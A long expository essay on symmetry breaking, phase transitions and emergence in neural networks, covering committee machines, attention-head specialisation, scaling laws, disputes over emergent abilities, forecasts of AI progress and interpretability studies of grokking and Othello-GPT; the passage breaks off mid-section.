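Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) proved in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* that, under a broad class of training rules that includes the common ones, two interchangeable units with the same weights at one step have the same weights at the next. Picking the training examples at random doesn't separate them, because both units receive the same examples. More generally, one step can multiply the distance between two units by at most 1 + ηK, where η is the step size and K measures how strongly the updates depend on the weights. Identical units are at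 distance zero, so they stay identical. With large enough steps, units that differ can also merge, and after that they never separate.

Engineers therefore start the weights at random values. These play the part of the stray field that decides which way a magnet points.

### The committee machine

Physicists have studied specialisation since the early 1990s in a simple network called the committee machine, whose output combines the responses of its hidden units with equal weight, like a committee vote. One committee machine, the teacher, has fixed weights, and another, the student, adjusts its weights to match the teacher's outputs on random inputs. Each has K hidden units, and each unit has N weights, one for each component of the input.

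The order parameter measures how much more closely a student unit's weights match those of one particular teacher unit than those of the others. Before specialisation, every student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally, so the order parameter is zero. Afterwards, each student unit has begun to match a different teacher unit.

Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated when this happens for ReLU units, in the limit where K is very large and N is much larger still. What matters is α, the number of training examples per adjustable weight. Its critical value is:

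α<sub>c</sub> = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

Here β is the inverse of the training temperature, which measures the amount of random noise in training. Without noise, the first term vanishes and α<sub>c</sub> is about 0.57, so a student with 20,000 weights would need roughly 11,400 examples. Up to that point, extra examples do not reduce the student's error on new inputs. Beyond it, the order parameter grows as the square root of α − α<sub>c</sub>. The magnetisation of the mean-field magnet follows the same square-root law just below its critical temperature.

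Adding data works like cooling the magnet. The penalty is a sum over examples, so every new example adds to the penalty for a poor match, while the number of possible settings of the weights stays the same. When training is very noisy, only the product αβ matters, so doubling the data has the same effect as halving the temperature.

The type of transition depends on the type of unit. In earlier calculations, units with a smooth, S-shaped response specialised suddenly, and the student was liable to get stuck in the unspecialised state. Afanah and Rosenow found that ReLU units specialise continuously. However, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) reports that with limited data the change can become discontinuous even for ReLU units. It also identifies conditions in which noisy training would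 take exponentially long to reach the specialised state, unless the student's weights start close to the teacher's.

Both calculations use the replica method, in which physicists imagine many copies of the student learning from the same data and work out how similar the copies become. To finish the calculation, they assume that every pair of copies is equally similar. This assumption, called replica symmetry, is separate from the permutation symmetry of the units. Afanah and Rosenow leave open whether the assumption holds for their model.

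### Attention heads and the amount of data

A committee machine trained on random numbers is very different from a language model. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) looked for the same kind of transition in attention heads. They began with BERT, which fills in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next one.

They trained a small version of BERT, with four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of between 1,000 and 60,000 passages from books and Wikipedia. At each size they trained five models from different random starts, and kept the version of each that did best on passages it hadn't seen. They tested the models on 1,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal, already marked to show which words depend on which. In "the dog barked", for example, "dog" depends on "barked" as its subject. The score was the share of words that the best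 single head linked most strongly to the word they depend on.

The score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the models' error in filling in words changed abruptly over the same range. Models with too little data overfitted the passages they had. The five runs also differed most from one another near the rise, as physicists would expect near a continuous phase transition, where small disturbances have large effects.

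A steep rise in one small model could still be an ordinary gradual change, and Catteau and colleagues accept that finite experiments cannot establish a true phase transition. A magnet's transition narrows as the magnet grows, so a rise that became steeper in larger models would be stronger evidence of one. The number of passages needed also depended partly on the size of the training steps, not just on the data. The score measures how well the best head tracks grammar, which is only indirect evidence of how much the heads have diverged.

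To get exact results, Catteau and colleagues studied a simplified attention layer. Each example is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a list of D numbers. Every token contains random noise, and one also contains a signal that the layer has to pick out. Each head has its own D weights. It scores every token by how well the token matches those weights, then divides its attention among the tokens in proportion to the exponentials of their scores. The layer averages the heads' results.

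The simplest version has two heads and a signal with two parts. One part is the same in every sequence, while the other flips its sign at random between sequences. Suppose one head has adapted to one sign, so that the right token scores 2 and nine noise tokens each score 0. The head gives the right token e²/(e² + 9), or 45 per cent, of its attention. When the sign flips, the right token's score becomes −2 and its share falls to 1.5 per cent. If the other head has adapted to the opposite sign, the two heads' average share is 23 per cent whichever sign appears, compared with 10 per cent for attention spread evenly. The heads therefore need to specialise to make good use of the flipping part.

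The control parameter is again a ratio, the number of training sequences divided by D. The order parameters are the overlaps between each head's weights and each part of the signal, and between the heads themselves. Below a critical ratio, the two heads are identical, and both match the constant part of the signal but not the flipping part. Above it, one head has a positive overlap with the flipping part and the other has a negative overlap of the same size.

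This is a second-order phase transition. The overlaps grow continuously from zero, but their curves have a corner at the critical ratio, and so does the curve for the error on new sequences. The corners are perfectly sharp only if D and the number of sequences both go to infinity. Simulations with D = 2,000 came close to the predictions.

When the signal has several parts of different strengths, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest, each at its own critical ratio. Catteau and colleagues found a similar cascade when they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token in artificial sequences. The next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others, and models trained on more data used more of the groups. In BERT, however, the four most common grammatical relations all appeared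 at about the same dataset size, so it isn't clear that real language produces such a cascade.

Heads can also break the symmetry without learning anything useful. In the simplified layer, this happens when regularisation, a penalty on large weights, is weak. Over a range of ratios below the one at which the heads specialise, they differ from each other but match the signal equally well. Their differences only fit accidents of the training sequences, and neither head has learned the flipping part. Differences between a model's heads therefore don't show that it has gained an ability.

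These results rest on the replica-symmetric assumption, which nobody has proved for this model. Catteau and colleagues found support for it in the cases they simulated, but they warn that it needs particular scrutiny when regularisation is weak, which is also when the phase of useless differences occurs.

If the assumption holds, the simplified layer is a case where construction succeeds. Catteau and colleagues calculated the critical ratio from the architecture, the training objective and the statistics of the data, without training the network first. They could do this because they had planted the signal themselves and knew which overlaps to calculate, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the patterns in English.

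### Learning in stages

Researchers had mostly studied specialisation as an event at a certain time in training. When every training step uses new text, the amount of data grows with training time, so a transition in the amount of data can look like a sudden improvement partway through. Catteau and colleagues derived that, for their simplified layer, the critical ratio and the time of specialisation both equal 1/C when suitably rescaled, where C measures how sharply the error curves downwards as the heads leave the unspecialised state. The result for the ratio requires strong regularisation, and the result for the time requires very small starting weights. They add that some sudden changes in ability may come purely from the training process and have no counterpart in the amount of data.

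In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make the much broader proposal that changes of symmetry are the main reason why networks learn in stages, why their complexity adapts to the task, and why their later layers respond to more abstract features. They consider other symmetries besides permutation. For example, doubling the weight into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output unchanged.

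They reason that identical units act as a single unit, so a network in a symmetrical state has fewer effective weights. Its error stays on a plateau until some of these units become different, which increases the number of effective weights. A penalty on large weights can make units identical again.

In one experiment, the units of a small network began almost identical and separated during training, at about the times when the error was falling fastest. In another, an ordinary image classifier's internal responses to different images of the same class became nearly the same, while those of a classifier whose symmetries had been removed stayed varied.

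The timing in the first experiment is weak evidence about causes. A network cannot compute a more complicated function while its units are all alike, so we would expect the units to separate as the network improves in any case. The experiment with the image classifier is better evidence, because Ziyin and colleagues changed the symmetry themselves and observed the effect. But it concerns how the network represents images and doesn't show why learning happens in stages. They acknowledge that symmetry may have to be combined with regularisation or noise, and that some of the same effects may occur without symmetry. They also cite Anderson in suggesting that symmetry could provide general laws of learning, although he warned about such parallels.

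Huang and Deng (2026) are more cautious in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. They distinguish "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly change, from feature learning, in which units develop specialised responses. They write that the change from lazy training to feature learning resembles symmetry breaking in some models but leaves the network's exact permutation symmetry intact. The units may also remain statistically interchangeable, which means that over many random starts, every unit is equally likely to develop a given response. The choice of order parameter, and whether there is a sharp transition at all, depend on the model.

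Part of this caution would also apply to magnets. The laws that govern a magnet stay symmetrical after it has settled, and over many coolings it would point each way equally often. The more important way magnets and networks differ is in what the outcome affects.

### Copies with the same behaviour

A compass shows which way a magnet points, but a network's answers don't reveal whether its two weights are 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, because both versions give the same answer to every input. A layer with 12 attention heads has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings.

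The two-unit network can't handle negative inputs until its units specialise, but which unit does which job has no effect on the network's behaviour. In a magnet, by contrast, both the strength and the direction of the magnetisation have measurable effects.

The choice of ordering does matter when someone combines two networks. Averaging the weights 1 and −1 with the weights −1 and 1 gives 0 and 0, so the combined network outputs zero for every input, although both originals were perfect. Huang and Deng describe how researchers avoid this by first reordering one network's units to match the other's. Weights partway between the two networks then work almost as well as the originals. This suggests that many solutions that look different are the same solution with the units in a different order.

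### The magnet's ingredients in a network

Networks have some of the mean-field magnet's five ingredients but lack others.

In a magnet, one up spin is just like another, and a single number, the magnetisation, describes the whole magnet. The units of a neural network all follow the same rule, but training gives each its own weights. Describing even Catteau and colleagues' layer with two heads takes seven numbers, for the heads' overlaps with the signal and with each other. Nobody knows how many numbers a similar description of a language model would need, or whether one exists.

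Permutation symmetry is exact because engineers built it into the architecture. But in ordinary training, the units start with random weights that already differ considerably, whereas a magnet just below its critical temperature can start out almost perfectly balanced. Ziyin and colleagues used very small starting weights to make the separation of units easy to see.

Training a neural network minimises a penalty on the training data, which takes the place of energy. Huang and Deng find this analogy fruitful, but point out that the penalty depends on the data and may change if engineers change how they train the network. The energy of a magnet, by contrast, follows from fixed laws.

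**Thermal equilibrium** is the weakest part of the comparison. Choosing examples at random adds noise to training, but the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the weights. Huang and Deng say the usual equilibrium formulas therefore need not apply. Engineers also often stop training before the weights have settled.

Specialisation doesn't need heat, however. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, 2026) compares learning in a six-layer BERT to a physical system at zero temperature. The team silenced all but one of the 12 heads in the last layer and counted how many different tokens the remaining head could fill in correctly at least once. The average was about 3,500 of the roughly 28,000 different tokens that occurred in the test. A single number from a head's output was enough to fill in three or four tokens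 correctly. Nothing in the training procedure assigned particular tokens to particular heads, so Rosner and colleagues attribute the specialisation to the random starting weights.

The heads also reached more tokens together than separately. All 12 combined reached about 23,200, but only about 13,200 were within reach of at least one head on its own. The network adds the heads' contributions to each token's score, so a token can have the highest total without ranking first for any single head. These results come from one small model. They are evidence of specialisation but not of a phase transition, because Rosner and colleagues do not identify a critical point at which the heads separate.

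A magnet needs a very large number of spins for its direction to last. In a neural network, two units are enough for lasting specialisation, because the weights stay fixed once training stops, with no heat to disturb them. Large numbers still matter for a sharp transition, but they need not be numbers of interchangeable parts. Catteau and colleagues' simplest model always has two heads, while the number of weights in each head and the number of training sequences go to infinity.

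### Is there anything like rigidity?

Broken symmetry makes a crystal or a ruler rigid, but breaking permutation symmetry is unlikely to have a similar effect in a neural network. Goldstone's theorem, which predicts the slow waves in crystals, applies only to continuous symmetries. Permutation symmetry is discrete, since two units can't be partly swapped.

Iqbal, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and Goldstone modes for deep information propagation*, built networks that do have a continuous symmetry. In one version, each unit's value has a size and an angle, like an arrow on a page. Turning every arrow that enters the symmetrical layers by 30 degrees also turns every arrow that leaves them by 30 degrees. If the spread of the random starting weights is below a critical value, the arrows shrink towards nothing from layer to layer, and their angles are lost. If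 the spread is above that value, the arrows settle at a steady average size, and the turn is preserved through any number of layers.

The nearest equivalent of the ruler is a network in which a turn at one end produces the same turn at the other. This property has a practical use. Iqbal and colleagues trained 100-layer networks of this kind to classify pictures of clothing, without the usual methods for keeping deep networks stable. Training began to work at about the critical value, while comparable networks without the symmetry learned poorly.

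Iqbal and colleagues explain that the resemblance to physics is only partial. Their order parameter measures the size of the arrows, whereas a magnet's measures how well the parts line up. In their basic networks no symmetry relates one unit to another, so they think it makes little sense to ask whether the units are aligned. The symmetry is also unrelated to the task, since they added it to help information travel through the network.

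Ordinary language models also have some continuous symmetries. An attention head compares tokens using two tables of weights, and Ziyin and colleagues point out that any reversible change to one table leaves the comparison the same if a matching change to the other table undoes it. The model's output therefore stays the same. Moving a whole crystal to one side similarly leaves its energy the same, but people can see that the crystal has moved and can hear the sound waves that travel through it.

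A ruler is rigid because its atoms respond to one another. The weights of a language model respond to one another only during training, when the update to each weight depends on the others. Changing one weight in a finished model does not change the others.

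## Can a larger model's abilities be extrapolated from smaller ones?

Anderson denied that anyone could understand large collections of particles by "simple extrapolation" from a few. AI companies rely on a similar kind of extrapolation when they plan a new model. Training the largest models costs too much for trial and error, so researchers experiment on small ones and extrapolate from the results. This works very well for the average error in predicting text, but much less well for particular abilities, such as adding numbers.

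### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a large model's error from the errors of smaller ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe the most widely used version, which has this form:

L = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

L is the average penalty per token on text the model hasn't seen, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five numbers by training small models of various sizes and choosing the values that fit the results best. E is the penalty that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. If a and b are both 0.3, for example, ten times as many weights halve the second term, and ten times as much text halves the third. Doing both takes a hundred times as much computing, so each hundredfold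 increase in computing halves the part of the penalty above E.

A 2020 study reported that the error of language models falls predictably as they are scaled up over many orders of magnitude, but researchers took years to get the details right. The study recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of text. A 2022 study found that both should grow at the same rate. By then, companies had trained several large models on too little text.

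Lourie and colleagues blame much of the trouble on poorly chosen settings, such as the size of the training steps. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. About 8 per cent of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. The law therefore describes well-tuned models. Even then, Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors build up when researchers extrapolate to much larger sizes.

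Researchers have successfully used scaling laws to extrapolate prediction error from smaller models to larger ones. In this respect, prediction error resembles the pressure of an ideal gas, Norton's example of a quantity that physicists can extrapolate from one molecule to many. But researchers found the scaling laws by training many models and measuring them, rather than by deriving the laws from the training rule. Anderson expected scientists to discover the laws of large systems the same way.

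### Reports of sudden abilities

In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt borrowed Anderson's title for a series of essays, *More Is Different for AI*. He argued that as AI systems grew, they would keep developing new kinds of behaviour that people would not foresee if they only extended existing trends. One of his examples was GPT-3, which could do a new task when given a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it for this. Another was "grokking". A small network memorised its training examples within about 1,000 steps but still got almost every new example wrong. It began to learn the general rule only after about 100,000 steps.

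Steinhardt's other two main examples were cheaper storage and faster computers, which made new approaches to AI practical. These examples are weaker evidence about extrapolation because they changed what researchers could build rather than how one kind of model behaves as it grows. He also acknowledged that his list probably favoured striking and recent cases.

The best-known example of a jump in ability is three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) credits it to a 2022 study by Deep Ganguli and colleagues. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Over the same range, the error in predicting text fell smoothly.

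The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 "emergent abilities" of language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This definition depends on how performance changes with model size, while the sense of "emergent" that fits Anderson's argument depends on whether the system needs a higher-level description.

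Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) describes a project in which 450 researchers compiled 204 tasks for language models. Performance on most of the tasks improved smoothly and predictably as models got larger, and jumps were the exception.

### Does the scoring create the jumps?

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 as models grow, the share of perfect answers rises from 3 per cent to 33 per cent to 77 per cent. The model seems to improve suddenly on a test that counts only perfect answers, while a test that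 gives partial credit shows steady progress.

The addition results look much less dramatic when converted to accuracy per digit. If a model has to get three digits right independently, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent on each digit. The second model is also only about twice as large as the first, while the third is more than 13 times as large as the second. Accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 between the last two, so the improvement didn't speed up.

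Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong tokens in each answer, and reported that scores improved smoothly with model size. Berti and colleagues objected that this is a strange way to measure arithmetic. If a model answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, only one token may be wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Wei similarly argued that only the right answer matters in arithmetic.

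Wei's reply is a good reason to care about the all-or-nothing score, but it doesn't show that the score is unpredictable. Someone who can extrapolate p can also calculate p⁵. But long answers magnify small errors in p. If a researcher predicts 98 per cent accuracy per token and the true figure is 99, the forecast for a 50-token answer will be 36 per cent instead of 61. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo don't explain how to tell in advance which measures will show a jump, or when.

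Some jumps also remain when answers are scored with partial credit. Berti and colleagues list several from Wei's paper, including translation from French to English and writing words in the phonetic alphabet. They also describe a 2024 study in which Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and measured how much probability each assigned to the correct choice in multiple-choice exams. The models stayed near chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then they improved quickly.

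Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two collections of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp jump on any of 12 tests. But an average over thousands of models could hide jumps that happen at different sizes in different models.

### The luck of the starting weights

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't tell whether a jump in ability comes from the size or from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights. In one task, the models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly.

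The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next size up happened to succeed. On counting, a similar task, Zhao and colleagues found that one random seed produced a sharp jump and another produced nearly steady progress, with the same data and settings.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so Schaeffer's objection doesn't explain them. Zhao's team also found a true threshold. Single-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide they were, but once models had three layers, some runs suddenly did very well. This threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

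To test larger models with less compute, Zhao and colleagues took two existing language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further. They did this 80 times for each model. When exam questions made up a tenth of the new training data, some copies of the smaller model scored close to zero because they hadn't relearned how to answer in the multiple-choice format. Others scored at least 25 per cent, which is chance level. Every copy of the larger model scored about chance level or better. The split therefore mainly reflects whether the copies had relearned the format, and is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

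In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a set of language models whose makers saved copies throughout training, and examined ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. In one task, the model received a sequence of numbers, then the start of the same sequence again, and had to continue it. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between runs.

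When a model did learn the task, the probability it gave the right token jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular earlier tokens. This resembles the sharp rise in specialisation that Catteau and colleagues found as they gave models more data. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy from just before it. The earlier copy could then do the task about as well as the later one, which is good evidence that the new attention patterns caused the jump.

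Another of their experiments suggests how sudden changes can add up to a smooth scaling law. They trained a one-layer model to calculate 16 output bits, each of which depended on three of 16 input bits. The total error stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever the model learned the rule for another output. With only 16 rules to learn, the steps are easy to see. Ordinary text contains far more patterns, each with a tiny effect on the total error, so the many small steps could look like a smooth curve.

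Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Its output changed abruptly from fragments to recognisable words, but the curve of its average error showed nothing unusual at that point. Because this result comes from one small model, it is weak evidence for anything more general.

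Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which prediction error itself changed abruptly. Gu's team mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies' share of the data was below a critical value, models learned almost none of the facts in them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Above that value, they learned many. The same happened as the team increased model size, and the jumps remained when the team measured prediction error on the biographies instead of counting correct answers.

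### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Many researchers try to forecast a model's abilities in two steps. They first use a scaling law to predict its error on text, and then use smaller models to estimate the score that usually goes with that error. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models trained on the same data to the same error tend to have similar abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ.

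The relationship between a model's error and its abilities isn't perfectly reliable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical errors can perform very differently on tasks. A more basic problem is that a new, larger model is supposed to reach a lower error than any earlier model. No existing model shows which abilities go with that error, so researchers have to extrapolate the abilities as well as the error.

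How well extrapolation works varies from task to task. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks follow a reliable trend. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions, but that forecasts of task performance are generally much noisier than forecasts of error. It adds that later stages of training can change a model's scores substantially even when the computing used for the first stage stays the same.

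Forecasts improve when researchers can observe part of the training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts other models' future accuracy from their accuracy so far and their errors on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. It helped that the network didn't assume every task follows the same kind of curve, because accuracy improves steadily with size on some tasks but levels off or falls on others. The method is less useful for deciding whether to train a model at all, because it needs results from a model that is already partly trained.

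### Trends across the industry

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. From then on, the highest score on the index rose from about 137 in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year. Extending that line gives a score of about 167 for early November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, five points above the previous record. They note that this is "just one data point".

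An earlier change of pace matters more. Models without the reasoning feature had improved by only about 6 points a year. At that rate, someone who started from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have predicted about 148 for November 2026, 26 points too low. The gap probably arose mainly because companies found a new way to train and use models, which no scaling law for the old method could have included. Unlike a scaling law, the index follows models over time rather than by size, so it also depends on investment and new ideas. According to another Epoch AI analysis, progress on several measures of ability sped up in 2024, but it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

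A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee any particular ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest index scores.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most were too low, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. By October 2026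 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and Todd writes that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem too.

Other forecasts were closer, or too high. In a survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025. Many worked in AI, and half expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. They predicted 62 per cent on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82, and were slightly too high on a programming test. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

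A result that forecasters underestimated may still have been predictable by extrapolation. Todd says he wasn't sure the faster trend after 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Epoch AI suggests that some people underestimated progress on the cybersecurity test because they didn't extend existing trends. More extrapolation would have helped in both cases. The open problems in mathematics are better evidence of the limits of extrapolation. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and he gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving an open problem by the end of 2027.

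### Does Anderson's point need a sudden jump?

Extrapolation works best for averages, such as the error over a large body of text or the share of training runs that succeed. It works less well for predicting which ability a particular model will gain, and when. It also works only while models keep the same basic design and training. Anderson's doubts about simple extrapolation therefore apply only partly to language models.

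The dispute over jumps doesn't settle Anderson's larger point. As Berti and colleagues observe, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in his sense. The share of perfect five-token answers can rise sharply just because the metric raises p to the fifth power, with no need for a new description of the model. And magnetisation grows smoothly as a magnet cools, yet physicists still need the concept to explain how the magnet behaves.

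Predicting a result is also different from understanding it. An insurer can predict next year's road accidents fairly accurately from the totals of previous years without knowing why any of them will happen. Likewise, researchers can use a scaling law to forecast how well the next model will predict text, although nobody knows what the model will have to learn to do so. They can forecast prediction error better than almost anything else about a model, but they can't tell from that forecast alone whether the model will be able to add.

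If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are right about a task, they have refuted Wei's claim that nobody could have predicted the improvement, but they haven't shown that anyone can explain the ability from the training rule and the weights without new concepts. To find out whether anyone can, researchers need the evidence from inside the model that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Berti and colleagues say that such evidence is beginning to appear for a handful of abilities, but that most of the 137 on Wei's list remain untested for it.

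## Do trained networks need concepts of their own?

Anderson also claimed that people need new concepts to understand each level of complexity, as physicists needed electron pairs to explain superconductivity. If this holds for neural networks, researchers looking inside a trained one should find variables that are absent from the training rule and explain the network's behaviour better than a list of weights.

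### The screening-off test

Krakauer and colleagues propose that a higher-level description is evidence of emergence only if a few such variables predict what the system does and "screen off" the details beneath them, meaning that knowing the details as well would barely improve the prediction. Engineers who work with fluids, for example, use pressure and total mass and ignore the positions of the molecules. In a language model, the details are the weights and the activations, the numbers that units pass to one another while the network runs.

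Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and say that emergence typically involves at least some of them:

- Scaling: adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- Compression: the system itself uses a compressed representation.
- Novel bases: the system develops a small "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
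- Generalisation: abilities that the system gained from one task work on others.

Studies of a single trained network are mostly relevant to compression and novel bases. Researchers may be able to read a variable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. To show that the network does use it, they also need to change the variable and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

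### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113 as a clock wraps round at 12. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. As in Steinhardt's example of grokking, the network memorised these pairs quickly but learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

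Nanda and colleagues found that the network puts the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. It works out 50 + 80 roughly like this:

1. On one circle, each step from a number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. This puts 50 at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees, ignoring full turns. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0.34 and 0.94 for 50, and 0.85 and −0.53 for 80.
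2. It combines them using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53, or about 0.79. The matching identity for sines gives 0.62. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is 70.1 + 328.1 less a full turn.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and 38.2 degrees. The number 17 is at exactly 38.2 degrees, so it scores 1, while 18 scores 0.71. But 25 is only 3.2 degrees away and scores 0.998, so one circle barely separates it from the right answer.
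4. It does the same on four more circles, with steps of 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores. If all the circles count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4, because on one of the other circles 25 is almost opposite the right answer.

When Nanda and colleagues kept only the patterns for these five circles in the network's output, its error fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the signals for the circles from its last hidden layer, it did worse than random guessing. The five step sizes and some school trigonometry therefore predict almost all of the behaviour that more than 200,000 weights produce, so this network passes the screening-off test very well.

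The description also helps explain the sudden improvement. The circles formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the error on new sums stayed high. The error fell only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. However, Nanda and colleagues could measure this progress only because they had already analysed the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would come. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a later theory that treats memorising and generalising as competing mechanisms, one of which is more efficient. The theory predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule loses it after further training on too little data, and experiments confirmed this.

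A formula can fit a network's outputs well without describing the method the network uses. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contrasts this "clock" method with a "pizza" method that other networks use. A pizza network adds the two points on the circle like arrows laid end to end, instead of adding their angles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial set of pizza outputs. Researchers can tell the two methods apart by checking whether the network's confidence in the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers, as it does in the pizza method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. A network can therefore have more than one correct higher-level description,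 some shared with other networks and some not, just as a magnet shares its critical exponent with brass but not its critical temperature.

### The board in Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns to place discs and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares. They didn't give the model the rules or any description of a board, not even the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

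The model could not have done this by memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and it still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

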